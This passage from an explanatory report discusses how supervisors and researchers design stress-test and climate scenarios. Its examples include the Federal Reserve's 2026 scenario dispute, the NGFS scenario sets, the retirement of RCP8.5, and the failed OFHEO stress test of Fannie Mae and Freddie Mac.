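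If unemployment rises by 4 points and house prices fall by 20 percent, u and h are both 2, D² is 5, and the distance is about 2.2. If house prices instead rise by 20 percent, h is −2, D² is 20, and the distance is about 4.5. Each variable moves just as far as before, but the combination is much more unusual. If the variables are normally distributed, about 8 percent of outcomes are at least as far from the average as the first combination, and only about 1 in 22,000 are at least as far as the second.

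Now suppose the supervisor allows any scenario with a distance of up to 2. A credit card lender whose losses depend only on unemployment has its worst case when unemployment rises by 4 points and house prices fall by 12 percent. The scenario includes that fall in house prices because it is what one would expect with that much unemployment. Any other figure would make the scenario less plausible without increasing the lender's losses. Breuer and colleagues prove more generally that a designer who wants to stress only some of the variables gets the most plausible scenario by setting the others to their expected values, given the stressed ones.

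A mortgage lender whose losses depend only on house prices has a different worst case, in which house prices fall by 20 percent and unemployment rises by 2.4 points. No single scenario within the limit is the worst for both lenders. In the best compromise, unemployment rises by about 3.6 points and house prices fall by about 18 percent, and each lender loses about nine-tenths of what it would in its own worst case.

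That is a small sacrifice for being able to compare the two lenders. It would be much larger if they had opposite weaknesses, for example if one lost money when interest rates rose and the other when they fell. A common scenario would then be mild for at least one of them.

The method has serious limits. It needs a model that turns any scenario into a loss, and the search may pick the scenarios where the model exaggerates losses most. It also needs correlations, which people usually estimate from data on mostly ordinary years. In a crisis, things that normally move separately often fall together, so the combinations that matter most may look less plausible than they are. The result can also be hard to explain, because a bank's board may follow a story about a housing crash more easily than a point on the edge of an ellipse.

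### Starting from failure, or from thousands of futures

A reverse stress test starts from an institution's failure and searches for the conditions that would cause it. British regulators began requiring banks to run these tests after the financial crisis, mainly as an exercise for the banks' own managers.

In the example, suppose the credit card lender would run out of capital if unemployment rose by 5 points, and the mortgage lender if house prices fell by 20 percent. Many scenarios would ruin each lender, and the reverse test finds the most plausible one. For the card lender, it is a 5-point rise in unemployment with a 15 percent fall in house prices, at a distance of 2.5. For the mortgage lender, it is a 20 percent fall in house prices with a 2.4-point rise in unemployment, at a distance of 2. Both lenders would survive the common scenario described above, but the reverse test shows that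 the mortgage lender is closer to failing and what kind of scenario would make it fail.

A reverse test can also reveal dangers that a standard scenario leaves out. In the American scenario, interest rates fall as unemployment rises. The Levy Economics Institute objects that this excludes a recession in which rising costs push up inflation and the central bank keeps rates high, so that banks lose money on loans and bonds at the same time. Someone who asked what could ruin a bank with many long-term bonds would quickly think of high interest rates. A supervisor can also write such a recession into a scenario directly. The scenario that the Bank of England (2025) described in remarks accompanying its results combined a severe global supply shock with a deep recession and rising inflation.

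The weak point of reverse stress tests is that the bank often runs them itself. Managers who want to avoid bad news can choose a failure that only a catastrophe nobody could prepare for would cause, and then conclude that there is nothing to do.

Katarzyna Budnik, an economist at the ECB, has worked with colleagues on a method that simulates thousands of possible futures, using a model that links the economies of the euro area to individual banks. A supervisor can then see the range of outcomes for a bank's capital instead of one number. For example, if a bank fell below its minimum capital in 200 of 10,000 simulations, the estimated probability of that would be 2 percent. The supervisor can also examine what those 200 futures have in common, which makes the exercise a kind of reverse stress test for many banks at once.

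This method would show, for instance, that one group of banks gets into trouble mainly when property prices collapse and another mainly when interest rates jump. A single scenario with falling interest rates would miss the second group. The method could also help a supervisor choose a common scenario by showing how many of the bad futures each candidate resembles.

But the simulations all come from one model, so thousands of them can share the same mistake. Banks also can't reasonably run thousands of scenarios through their own systems, and a legal capital requirement would be difficult to base on simulations that nobody outside the central bank can easily check.

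The Federal Reserve has taken a much smaller step in this direction. Under the rules it adopted in September 2026, the largest trading banks will face two global market shocks a year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count, as 鲍 reports. A bank that arranges its trades to do well in one shock may still do badly in the other.

### The dispute over the 2026 scenario

The Federal Reserve published a draft of its 2026 scenario in October 2025 and received five comments. One unnamed commenter called both the recession and the market shock overly severe and implausible. The commenter objected to several individual values and to their combination, and wanted history to guide the design as a whole.

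The commenter complained that the proposed rule allowed share prices to fall by up to 60 percent, more than in the financial crisis, and that they would fall more than twice as fast as they ever had. The Federal Reserve's figures partly support this. Share prices fell by 48 percent in the 2007–2009 crisis and by 46 percent in the recessions of 1973 and 2001, compared with 58 percent in the final scenario. The Federal Reserve replied that a scenario may go beyond history, and that a larger fall made sense when shares were expensive. It added that in past slumps an average of 63 percent of the fall came in the last two quarters before the low point. The scenario is still faster than that average, with 67 percent of the fall in a single quarter.

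The commenter wanted the extra yield on BBB corporate bonds to peak at 4.8 percentage points instead of 5.7. The Federal Reserve had a better answer here, because the figure reached 5.95 points in the financial crisis, although the scenario starts from a lower level and reaches its peak in three quarters instead of five. The commenter also asked why commercial property prices should fall by 40 percent in the draft when they fell by only 30 percent in the 2025 scenario, which had a similar starting point and a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve said the 2025 figure was the outlier, since prices fell by about 40 percent in the scenarios from 2021 to 2024.

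The objection to combining severe values is harder to dismiss. The Federal Reserve set most of the variables over which it had some discretion in or near the top third of their ranges. Each value may be defensible alone, but several bad values together are rarer than any one of them. In the two-variable example, the credit card lender's worst case had a distance of 2, which rose to 2.2 when house prices fell by 20 percent instead of 12. The effect could be considerably larger with many variables, depending on how closely they are related.

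The Federal Reserve answered that the combination may not match any particular post-war recession, but that recessions have never been identical. It also cited its staff's research on how the variables in its scenarios move together. This reply is reasonable, but it includes no estimate of how improbable the 2026 combination is. If the Federal Reserve published a score like the one Figueres and colleagues calculate, the two sides would at least have a common number to debate.

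The commenter said markets had never suffered shocks like those in the market shock all at once. The Federal Reserve replied that the market shock is an extra component with a different purpose, and doesn't always have to move in the same direction as the recession.

The Federal Reserve mostly kept the story and severity of its draft, according to its *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2026). It reduced the market shocks for some commodities and certain mortgage-backed securities, but increased the fall in share prices from 54 to 58 percent.

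Governor Michael Barr had warned against inviting comments at all, in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025). He feared a "one-way ratchet" on capital requirements, because banks would object to whatever made the test harder for them. The Federal Reserve mostly resisted that pressure in its 2026 scenario, but one round of comments is too little to show whether Barr was wrong.

### What severity costs

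A stress test can't identify weak banks if its scenario is so mild that no bank could fail. Under the American formula, such a scenario also adds nothing to capital requirements beyond the 2.5 percent minimum.

A harsher scenario makes banks hold more capital, which makes them safer but may also make loans more expensive. Some borrowers would then go to lenders outside the banking rules, where supervisors see less. If a supervisor chose a deep enough recession, any bank able to survive it would be almost certain not to fail, but the public might pay more for that safety over the years than it would lose in the crises avoided.

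The right severity depends on what extra capital costs the economy, what a banking crisis costs, and how much the capital lowers the chance of one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra percentage point of capital costs the economy 0.05 percent of its output each year, and that a crisis costs 50 percent of a year's output in total. The extra point is then worth having if it lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by more than 0.1 percentage points. The first few points of capital probably lower it by much more than that, but later ones lower it by less because they only help in increasingly rare recessions. Economists disagree about the real costs, so a supervisor can't calculate the right severity from a formula.

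The trade-off is sharpest when the same scenario is used both to find weaknesses and to set legal requirements. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Federal Reserve should stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then try much stranger and harsher scenarios, since a bad result would not automatically raise a bank's capital requirement. But the bank would also have less reason to act on the result, unless its supervisor was prepared to insist.

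## Climate scenario sets that carry no probabilities

Supervisors already use climate scenarios to look for weaknesses without setting capital requirements, which is roughly how Appel would like them to use bank stress tests. Climate scenarios also come in sets of contrasting futures, and their developers mostly decline to say how likely each one is.

The Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario describes a single bad case, a deep recession, while a climate scenario set includes futures that hurt different banks. In one, governments cut emissions quickly, which hurts a bank that lends to coal companies. In another, they do very little, which eventually hurts a bank with mortgages on a low-lying coast. A bank that runs both can see how its losses depend on what the rest of the world does.

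Climate scenarios also cover a much longer period, usually running to 2100, while the Federal Reserve's scenario covers 13 quarters. No bank knows what loans it will hold in 2070, so results that far ahead are at best a rough guide to which kinds of lending are exposed.

### How the SSPs and RCPs fit together

Climate researchers treat the development of societies and the warming influence of greenhouse gases as separate questions. After a meeting in 2007, they picked four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) so that climate modellers could start work while other researchers were still writing the social pathways. The number in each RCP's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, which is roughly the extra heating of the planet compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. RCP2.6 requires deep cuts in emissions, while in RCP8.5 emissions roughly triple by 2100.

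The five SSPs describe societies without climate change or climate policy. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6* (O'Neill, Tebaldi and colleagues, 2016) describes SSP1 and SSP5 as fairly optimistic. Both have good education and fast growth, but SSP1 moves towards sustainable practices while SSP5 runs on fossil fuels. In SSP2, historical trends continue. In SSP3, countries are preoccupied with regional security, and SSP4 is a world of deep inequality.

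The matrix has the SSPs as columns and the forcing levels as rows, so each cell combines a kind of society with an amount of warming influence. To produce SSP2-4.5, a modeller takes the population and economy of SSP2, then adds climate policies until forcing in 2100 comes down to 4.5 watts per square metre. SSP5-4.5 is in the same row but needs much stronger policies, because its society would otherwise burn far more fossil fuel. The usual nickname for SSP5, "fossil-fuelled development", can be misleading here, because an SSP5 society can also bring its emissions to net zero, as the IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Box 1.4, Figure 1* shows.

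Some cells stay empty because no model can produce a scenario that fits them. But O'Neill and colleagues warn against confusing feasibility in a model with feasibility in the world. A future that is easy to reach in a model may be politically impossible, and one that no model produces may still happen.

Full climate models take a lot of computing, so modellers usually run only one cell in each row of the matrix, and other researchers reuse the resulting climate with the other societies in that row. This works only if the same total forcing produces much the same climate whichever society causes it. O'Neill and colleagues treated that as an open question, because land use and air pollution also affect regional weather. Ten years later, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, reported that these regional effects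 appear in individual models but don't form a consistent pattern across models. The shortcut therefore seems reasonable for now.

Both papers belong to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. If two groups run SSP2-4.5 and one gets more warming, the difference comes from their models, since the emissions are the same. Shared scenarios also make studies of different subjects easier to combine. If one team estimates flood damage in Bangladesh and another estimates wheat harvests in France, both using SSP2-4.5, a reader can treat the results as parts of the same future. If each team had invented its own scenario, the flood estimate might be for a world with 2°C of warming and the harvest estimate for one with 3°C. Small research groups also don't have to write their own scenarios, which many of them lack the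 resources to do.

The drawback is that everyone has to share a short list of scenarios. The 2016 design had eight for this century. Adding more would have taken substantial resources and would not always have been useful. O'Neill and colleagues cite research showing that global temperatures in two scenarios must differ by at least 0.3°C before local temperatures differ clearly over most of the world's land.

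### The NGFS scenarios

Banks need more than temperatures, so the NGFS adds economic and financial variables. Its 2024 set of long-term scenarios (NGFS (2024)) has seven futures in four groups, which differ in how ambitious climate policy is and when it starts:

| Group | Scenario | What happens | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Net Zero 2050 | Strict policies and innovation bring global CO2 emissions to net zero around 2050 | 1.4°C |
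| Orderly | Low Demand | People also change their habits and use much less energy | 1.1°C |
| Orderly | Below 2°C | Policies tighten gradually | 1.8°C |
| Disorderly | Delayed Transition | Governments add no policies until 2030, then act hard | 1.7°C |
| Hot house world | Nationally Determined Contributions | Governments meet all their pledges, including those without policies behind them yet | 2.3°C |
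| Hot house world | Current Policies | Governments keep only the policies they already have | 3.0°C |
| Too little, too late | Fragmented World | Countries act late and unevenly, and those with net zero targets get 80 percent of the way | 2.4°C |

In Net Zero 2050, warming peaks at 1.7°C and then declines. Transition risk is highest when policy is late or uneven, because companies have less time to adjust. Physical risk is highest in the hotter scenarios, and Fragmented World has a lot of both risks.

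Several models, run in sequence, produce the numbers. Three energy-economy models start from the population and growth of SSP2 and calculate how energy use, land use and emissions would change under each level of policy. They represent policy mainly by a shadow carbon price, the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions, which also stands in for regulations and subsidies. In Net Zero 2050, this price rises from $98 a tonne in 2025 to $294 in 2035.

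A simple climate model then turns the emissions into temperatures. An equation called a damage function estimates the economic output gradually lost to warming. Separate models cover droughts, heatwaves, floods and cyclones. An economic model called NiGEM combines the damage with the effects of climate policy to project output, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and house prices for more than 50 countries. The bank then has to use those variables to estimate the losses on its own loans.

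Each step uses the previous step's output as a fixed input, so an early error carries through to the final results. The damage function in the 2024 set, for instance, came from a paper that *Nature* retracted in December 2025. All seven scenarios also start from SSP2, so they differ much more in climate policy than in their assumptions about society. A bank can't use them to test how it would fare in the poorer and more divided world of SSP3.

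The NGFS says its scenarios are not forecasts, and that they are neither the most probable nor the most desirable futures. Shortly afterwards, though, it presents them as a way to show what "should happen", for example by bringing out the benefits of an early transition. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A supervisor testing a bank and a central banker arguing for climate policy may need different scenarios.

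### Why banks wanted shorter horizons

Many business loans mature within a few years, and banks tend to plan their capital only three to five years ahead. A lender shown large losses in 2050 can reasonably reply that its current loans will have been repaid by then. The long-term scenarios also change too smoothly to resemble a crisis. Some of the energy results are given at five-year intervals, so a sharp two-year slump might not show up in them.

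In 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which run to 2030. According to SDG News' *NGFS Launches Short-Term Climate Scenarios*, the NGFS built the four scenarios with a partly different group of modelling teams. In Highway to Paris, governments and companies move to clean energy in an orderly way. In Sudden Wake-Up Call, an abrupt policy change surprises investors. In Disasters and Policy Stagnation, extreme weather strikes one region after another while climate policy does not advance. In Diverging Realities, rich countries continue the transition while disasters hit the rest of the world and disrupt supplies.

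Responsible Investor's *NGFS releases first short-term climate scenarios* highlighted how the scenarios treat feedback loops and disasters that strike together. Feedback matters in a short scenario because worried lenders charge more, which slows the economy and makes loans riskier still. The short-term scenarios "Sudden Wake-Up Call" and "Disasters and Policy Stagnation" are much closer to a bank stress scenario than anything in the long-term set, and a bank can at least run them on its current loans.

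### The case for leaving probabilities out

Researchers have tried to put probabilities on future emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider that work valuable but don't use it, because it depends on subjective judgements and choices of method that the research community doesn't widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its likelihood is more than negligible.

The dispute over omitting probabilities began long before these scenarios. When the IPCC published emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, complained that policymakers would be left to guess how likely each one was. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that future emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities the way physical measurements do.

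The argument for leaving out probabilities works well for governments but is much weaker for banks. Emissions in 2060 depend partly on what governments decide, so an estimate of how likely they are to adopt a climate policy is of little use to a minister deciding whether to adopt it. The estimate might even change the outcome, if people saw a low number and decided that trying was pointless. A regional lender can't affect the world's carbon price, and it needs some view of how likely a high price is before it decides how much to lend to a coal company.

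Assigning probabilities to climate scenarios risks false precision. A supervisor can compare a recession scenario with dozens of past recessions, but there is no comparable record of societies deciding whether to stop using fossil fuels. If experts put the chance of a high-emissions future at 12 percent, the figure would mostly summarise their opinions, but many readers would take it for a measurement.

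Scientists do give probabilities for the climate's response once someone has fixed the emissions. In an early version of the new Medium scenario, described by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, the central estimate for 2100 is 2.8°C of warming, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 3.7°C and about a 2 percent chance of 4°C or more. The range comes from uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds and how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. To get the overall chance of 4°C, one would also need a weight for each scenario:

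P(4°C or more) = Σ P(scenario) × P(4°C or more, given the scenario)

Suppose there are only two scenarios, with a 2 percent chance under Medium and an invented 12 percent chance under a high-emissions scenario. If the high-emissions scenario gets a weight of 10 percent, the overall chance is 3 percent. If the two are weighted equally, it is 7 percent. Climate models supply the chance under each scenario, which is the second factor in the formula, but they can't help set the weights.

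The chance that the world follows any one scenario exactly is close to zero, so a probability assigned to a scenario has to cover all the futures that resemble it. Someone then has to decide where one group of futures ends and the next begins, which is another judgement that experts could dispute.

### What users do without them

Users who have to make a decision still need weights, and if nobody supplies them they will probably make up their own. One easy way is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. A bank that did this with the seven NGFS scenarios would in effect expect about 2.0°C of warming in 2100, a full degree less than in Current Policies. The figure is this low because four of the seven scenarios end below 2°C. The NGFS included them to compare several ways of limiting warming, and adding another such scenario would lower the bank's expected warming again.

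A user can also easily pick one scenario and treat it as the expected future. The NGFS seems aware that choosing is difficult, since in November 2025 it published notes to help users find the scenario that best fits their needs (NGFS (2025)). Such advice helps users who know what question to ask, but it doesn't help them much in judging what will probably happen.

Scenario designers also can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the scenarios at the top and bottom of their range to be less likely than those in the middle, because they designed the outer scenarios to be as high and as low as plausible. When they drop a scenario as implausible, they in effect give it a probability near zero. A few rough labels, such as "unlikely" for the extremes, would add little false precision and might prevent some serious misreadings.

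### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 shows how badly this can go wrong. Researchers published it in 2011, when global emissions had grown by 30 percent in a decade and clean energy was expensive. They chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios then available, which assume no new climate policy. In RCP8.5, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather and colleagues stress that it was never a likely outcome, even in a world that ignored climate change. Other baselines with much lower emissions were equally plausible, some as low as RCP4.5.

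But most users never saw those other baselines. They saw four RCPs, and only RCP8.5 came from a scenario without climate policy, so it was easy to conclude that it showed where the world was heading unless governments acted. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Climate scientists also had a practical reason to like RCP8.5, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather.

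Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wanted such scenarios "clearly labelled as unlikely worst cases rather than as business as usual" (quoted in Reason's *Climate Change*). Falling clean energy costs and flat coal use were making RCP8.5 less plausible every year.

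Treating RCP8.5 as the expected future probably overstated the harm of inaction, and it later made progress look more than twice as large as it does when measured from an average baseline. Measured from RCP8.5, current policies and technology appear to have prevented about 1.7°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues prefer to start from the average baseline, which had about 3.5°C of warming, and that leaves progress of around 0.7°C.

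Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy disputed the criticism later in 2020, replying that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of RCP8.5 and that it was still useful for estimating physical risk up to the middle of the century. The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four pathways differ little in their first 15 years and most of the disputed coal comes much later. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, by Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the scenario, quotes a 2021 defence of the label "business as usual" by Christopher Field and Marcia McNutt.

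A better defence is that very high warming doesn't require very high emissions. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, or forests and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide, moderate emissions could still cause 4°C of warming. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how high the water might rise, whatever caused the warming. Studies that used RCP8.5 to describe a much hotter world can therefore keep much of their value for testing extremes. They are misleading when someone presents their results as what will happen by 2100 without further action.

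### The new top of the range

Van Vuuren and colleagues set out the current position in April 2026, in their design for the seventh round of CMIP. They judge the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, to have become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Seven new scenarios take the place of the old set:

| Scenario | Emissions |
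|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until mid-century, then down to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | In line with the policies of 2025, which stay frozen |
| Medium-to-Low | Close to Medium until 2040, then gradually down to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Low | Low enough that warming probably stays below 2°C |
| Very Low | Low enough for warming of 1.5°C in 2100, after exceeding it by as little as plausible |
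| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts than in Very Low, then removal of more greenhouse gas than people emit |

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the final versions range from 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C in the previous set. The top of the range has fallen for the first time in four generations of scenarios, and the new High scenario has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of the old one. The designers have also dropped the baselines without climate policy. The new names describe emissions in plain words, which should make them harder to misread than a forcing level in watts.

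The High scenario still rests on demanding assumptions. It describes a world like SSP3, in which nationalism and regional conflict lead countries to abandon climate policy. Renewable energy might stop getting cheaper, perhaps because the materials for batteries and wind turbines become scarce. The world would burn considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, though less than geologists think exists in total. The scenario also leaves out economic harm from warming, so that researchers who study that harm can add it later without counting it twice. This omission makes the scenario less realistic where warming is greatest.

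Van Vuuren and colleagues want a high case for studying what happens if climate policy largely fails, including extreme weather, possible tipping points and the limits of adaptation. They say High is not "business as usual". In the preliminary version, High gave 2.5 to 4.4°C of warming for 2100, and by 2150 it roughly matched the warming of the old RCP8.5. The lower emissions therefore don't rule out a very hot future, and the World Climate Research Programme also warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100.

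Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. Some users will probably ignore this warning, because Medium sits in the middle and follows current policy, as someone looking for an expected case would want. It reaches 2.9°C in 2100. Treating it as the forecast would be a smaller mistake than treating RCP8.5 that way, but it would still ignore the chance that governments strengthen or abandon their policies.

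Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reported that the idea of dropping the scenario was neither new nor controversial among climate scientists. But President Trump posted in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called that false, and the IPCC doesn't write these scenarios. Hausfather did tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read RCP8.5 as business as usual. If everyone had called it an unlikely worst case from the start, its retirement would have been much harder to present as a failed forecast.

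### What supervisors do with the results

The Bank of England, the ECB and the Bank of Canada used the second version of the NGFS scenarios in their exercises, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore used the third, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank of Japan used the fourth. These supervisors share scenarios in a looser sense than American banks share the Federal Reserve's. Supervisors that used different versions can't easily compare their results, even for scenarios with the same name.

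The results of climate exercises mostly don't change banks' capital requirements. The Bank of England said it would not use its 2021 exercise to set them. The ECB used its 2022 test in its general assessment of each bank, but the results did not directly change capital requirements. In 2023 the Federal Reserve had six of the largest American banks run NGFS scenarios in a pilot exercise, which also had no effect on their capital requirements.

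The missing probabilities only partly explain why supervisors don't use climate scenarios to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve bases capital requirements on a recession whose probability it doesn't publish, and a supervisor could in principle do the same with one climate scenario. But it would have to justify choosing that scenario over the other six, and explain why a bank should hold capital today against losses that may come in 2050. The models used in climate exercises are also much less tested than those for recessions. For now, the exercises seem better suited to identifying banks that have poor data or haven't thought about climate risk.

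The NGFS cannot impose consequences because its members take part voluntarily (NGFS (2025)). The Federal Reserve joined in December 2020 and left on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. It said the network's work had broadened beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. The two other federal bank regulators in the network left within weeks.

The network continued its work after the Federal Reserve left, and published the short-term scenarios. It had 141 members in May 2024 and 147 in December 2025, though these counts somewhat overstate its strength because they give the Federal Reserve the same weight as the central bank of a very small country. In its strategy for 2026 and 2027, the NGFS still makes scenarios a priority, even though it says that the move to clean energy is losing momentum in several jurisdictions. American banks can still download the scenarios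 for free, but the Federal Reserve, which once had six of the largest banks run them, is no longer involved. One departure is limited evidence, but it suggests that a voluntary body can survive losing a powerful member and still lose much of its influence over the institutions that member supervises.

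## Revising scenarios and publishing them in advance

Users of a common reference scenario depend on its publisher to keep it up to date. The Federal Reserve writes a new recession scenario every year, the NGFS now takes about two years to produce each set of long-term scenarios, and the scenarios behind the IPCC's reports can stay in use for a decade. Frequent revision keeps a scenario close to current conditions, but it makes results harder to compare from one round to the next.

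### How often scenarios change

| Scenario | Usual interval | What leads to a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario | One year | A fixed deadline and new economic data |
| NGFS long-term scenarios | About two years | New climate policies, new data and changes to the models |
| Scenarios behind IPCC reports | 5 to 11 years | A new round of climate model experiments, and changes in emissions, technology and policy |

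The Federal Reserve's rules require it to give banks each year's scenarios by February 15, according to its 2025 proposal. Because the date is fixed, nobody has to prove that last year's scenario has gone wrong before replacing it. Much of the revision is routine. Staff enter new starting values for unemployment, share prices and other variables, then apply the severity rules to them. The Federal Reserve changes the severity rules much less often. It published them in 2013 and revised them in 2019 and September 2026.

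The NGFS published five versions of its long-term scenarios between 2020 and 2024, about one a year. That pace was awkward for supervisors, who need a long time to plan an exercise, and it partly explains why they used different versions. The NGFS has since slowed down. The fifth version came out in November 2024, so at a two-year interval the next would come out around the end of 2026.

Climate researchers revise their scenarios when they plan a new round of climate model experiments, whose results feed into the next IPCC assessment. The IPCC published its own emissions scenarios in 2000. Researchers published the RCPs in 2011, designed a set based on the SSPs in 2016 and replaced it in 2026. Modellers may spend years running a scenario before other researchers can use the results to study floods or harvests, so if a new set came out every year, most of those studies would be out of date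 before they were finished. But with infrequent revision, a scenario can stay in use long after researchers have begun to question it, as RCP8.5 and its successor did.

The models that estimate losses from a scenario also need revising. In 2026 the Federal Reserve ran its new scenario through nearly the same models as the year before, because it was still reviewing public comments on them. One year's delay probably does little harm, but an earlier American stress test shows what can happen when a regulator leaves its models unchanged for most of a decade.

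### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Congress had created OFHEO in 1992 to regulate them and told it to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen call the result a "spectacular failure" in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015).

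OFHEO took almost a decade to write the stress test, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002. That year Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded, in a paper published by Fannie Mae, that the risk of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac becoming insolvent would be "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters to June 2008. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had passed more narrowly in 2003 than it had appeared to, with capital almost exactly equal to the test's requirement.

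The test measured whether each company had enough capital to get through ten bad years. The law specified a large rise and a large fall in interest rates, and the company needed enough capital for whichever was worse. For mortgage losses, the law required OFHEO to find the worst record among loans made over at least two years in a group of neighbouring states. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then based the test's house price path on prices in that part of the country between 1984 and 1993.

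A statistical model estimated how likely each kind of mortgage was to default or be repaid early. It used the age of the loan, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth, along with a few other features. OFHEO adjusted the model to fit the losses in the four states, then ran the companies' current loans through it every quarter. In the simplified version that Frame and colleagues reconstructed, the capital needed for mortgage losses is roughly

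K = Σ (Lₜ − Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

summed over the 40 quarters of the test. Lₜ is the loss on defaulted loans in quarter t, Fₜ is the income from guarantee fees, and r is the interest rate used to convert future sums into today's money. If the fees outweigh the losses, K is negative and the loans need no capital at all.

OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. The resulting requirement was so low that it hardly mattered. Freddie Mac's stayed below 2 percent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while a simpler minimum set by law required the company to hold between 3 and 4.5 percent.

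### Separating the old model from the mild scenario

The test had two obvious faults. Its model was old, and its scenario was milder than the actual housing bust. House prices fell 11 percent from peak to trough in the scenario, compared with almost 18 percent in the bust. Frame and colleagues tried to find out how much each fault mattered. They didn't have OFHEO's data, so they used a large commercial dataset of loans that the two companies held or guaranteed. They looked only at 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

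They first ran OFHEO's original model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so that any error could not come from using a mild scenario. The model predicted that about 0.5 percent of the loans would default over two years, in both 2007 and 2008. The actual rates were about 2 percent and 2.5 percent, four to five times as high.

Refitting the same model every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data, cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. The relationship between borrowing and default had changed a lot. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had put down less than 10 percent was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down at least 40 percent. By the end of 2008, the ratio in the refitted model was 16.

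Finally, they added information that OFHEO's model lacked, such as credit scores, whether borrowers had documented their income, and county unemployment. The new version predicted the sharp rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but overpredicted defaults afterward. Unemployment and house prices measured more locally made the most difference. Credit scores and documentation added little, which is surprising because people often blame careless lending for the crisis.

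Frame and colleagues ran all three models through the ten-year test, using OFHEO's house prices and then the actual ones from the end of 2006 onwards. The table shows when the projected losses would have exceeded 0.45 percent of the loans, the minimum capital that the law already required for guarantees:

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices | Projected loss in Q3 2008, with OFHEO's prices |
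|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.5% |
| Refitted every quarter | Q4 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with extra information | Late 2007 | By Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

OFHEO's own version gave its warning in the same quarter the government took over the companies. Either refitting the model or using the actual house prices would have produced the warning three quarters earlier. Making both changes and adding the extra information would have produced it two years earlier. Neither fault fully explains the failure, because a harsher fall in house prices has a larger effect in a model that accounts for how sensitive borrowers have become to it.

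OFHEO could have refitted the model at the time, since the data existed. It could not have known in 2006 how far house prices would fall, and national prices had never fallen that far in the period covered by the indices. Frame and colleagues warn against concluding that OFHEO chose its scenario badly just because the actual crash was worse, since guarding against every possible crash can cost more than it saves. They do criticise the scenario's timing, because house prices rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters before they started to fall. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so many loans had passed through their riskiest period before prices began to fall.

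Even the best version in the table would have given little warning before 2006. With actual house prices and the extra information, the test still implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible, and blame the assumption that the companies would take on no new loans during the ten years. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 left them out. In 2002, the General Accounting Office had advised against including new loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. That worry was reasonable, but assuming that there would be no new loans was also speculative and turned out to be a bad guess.

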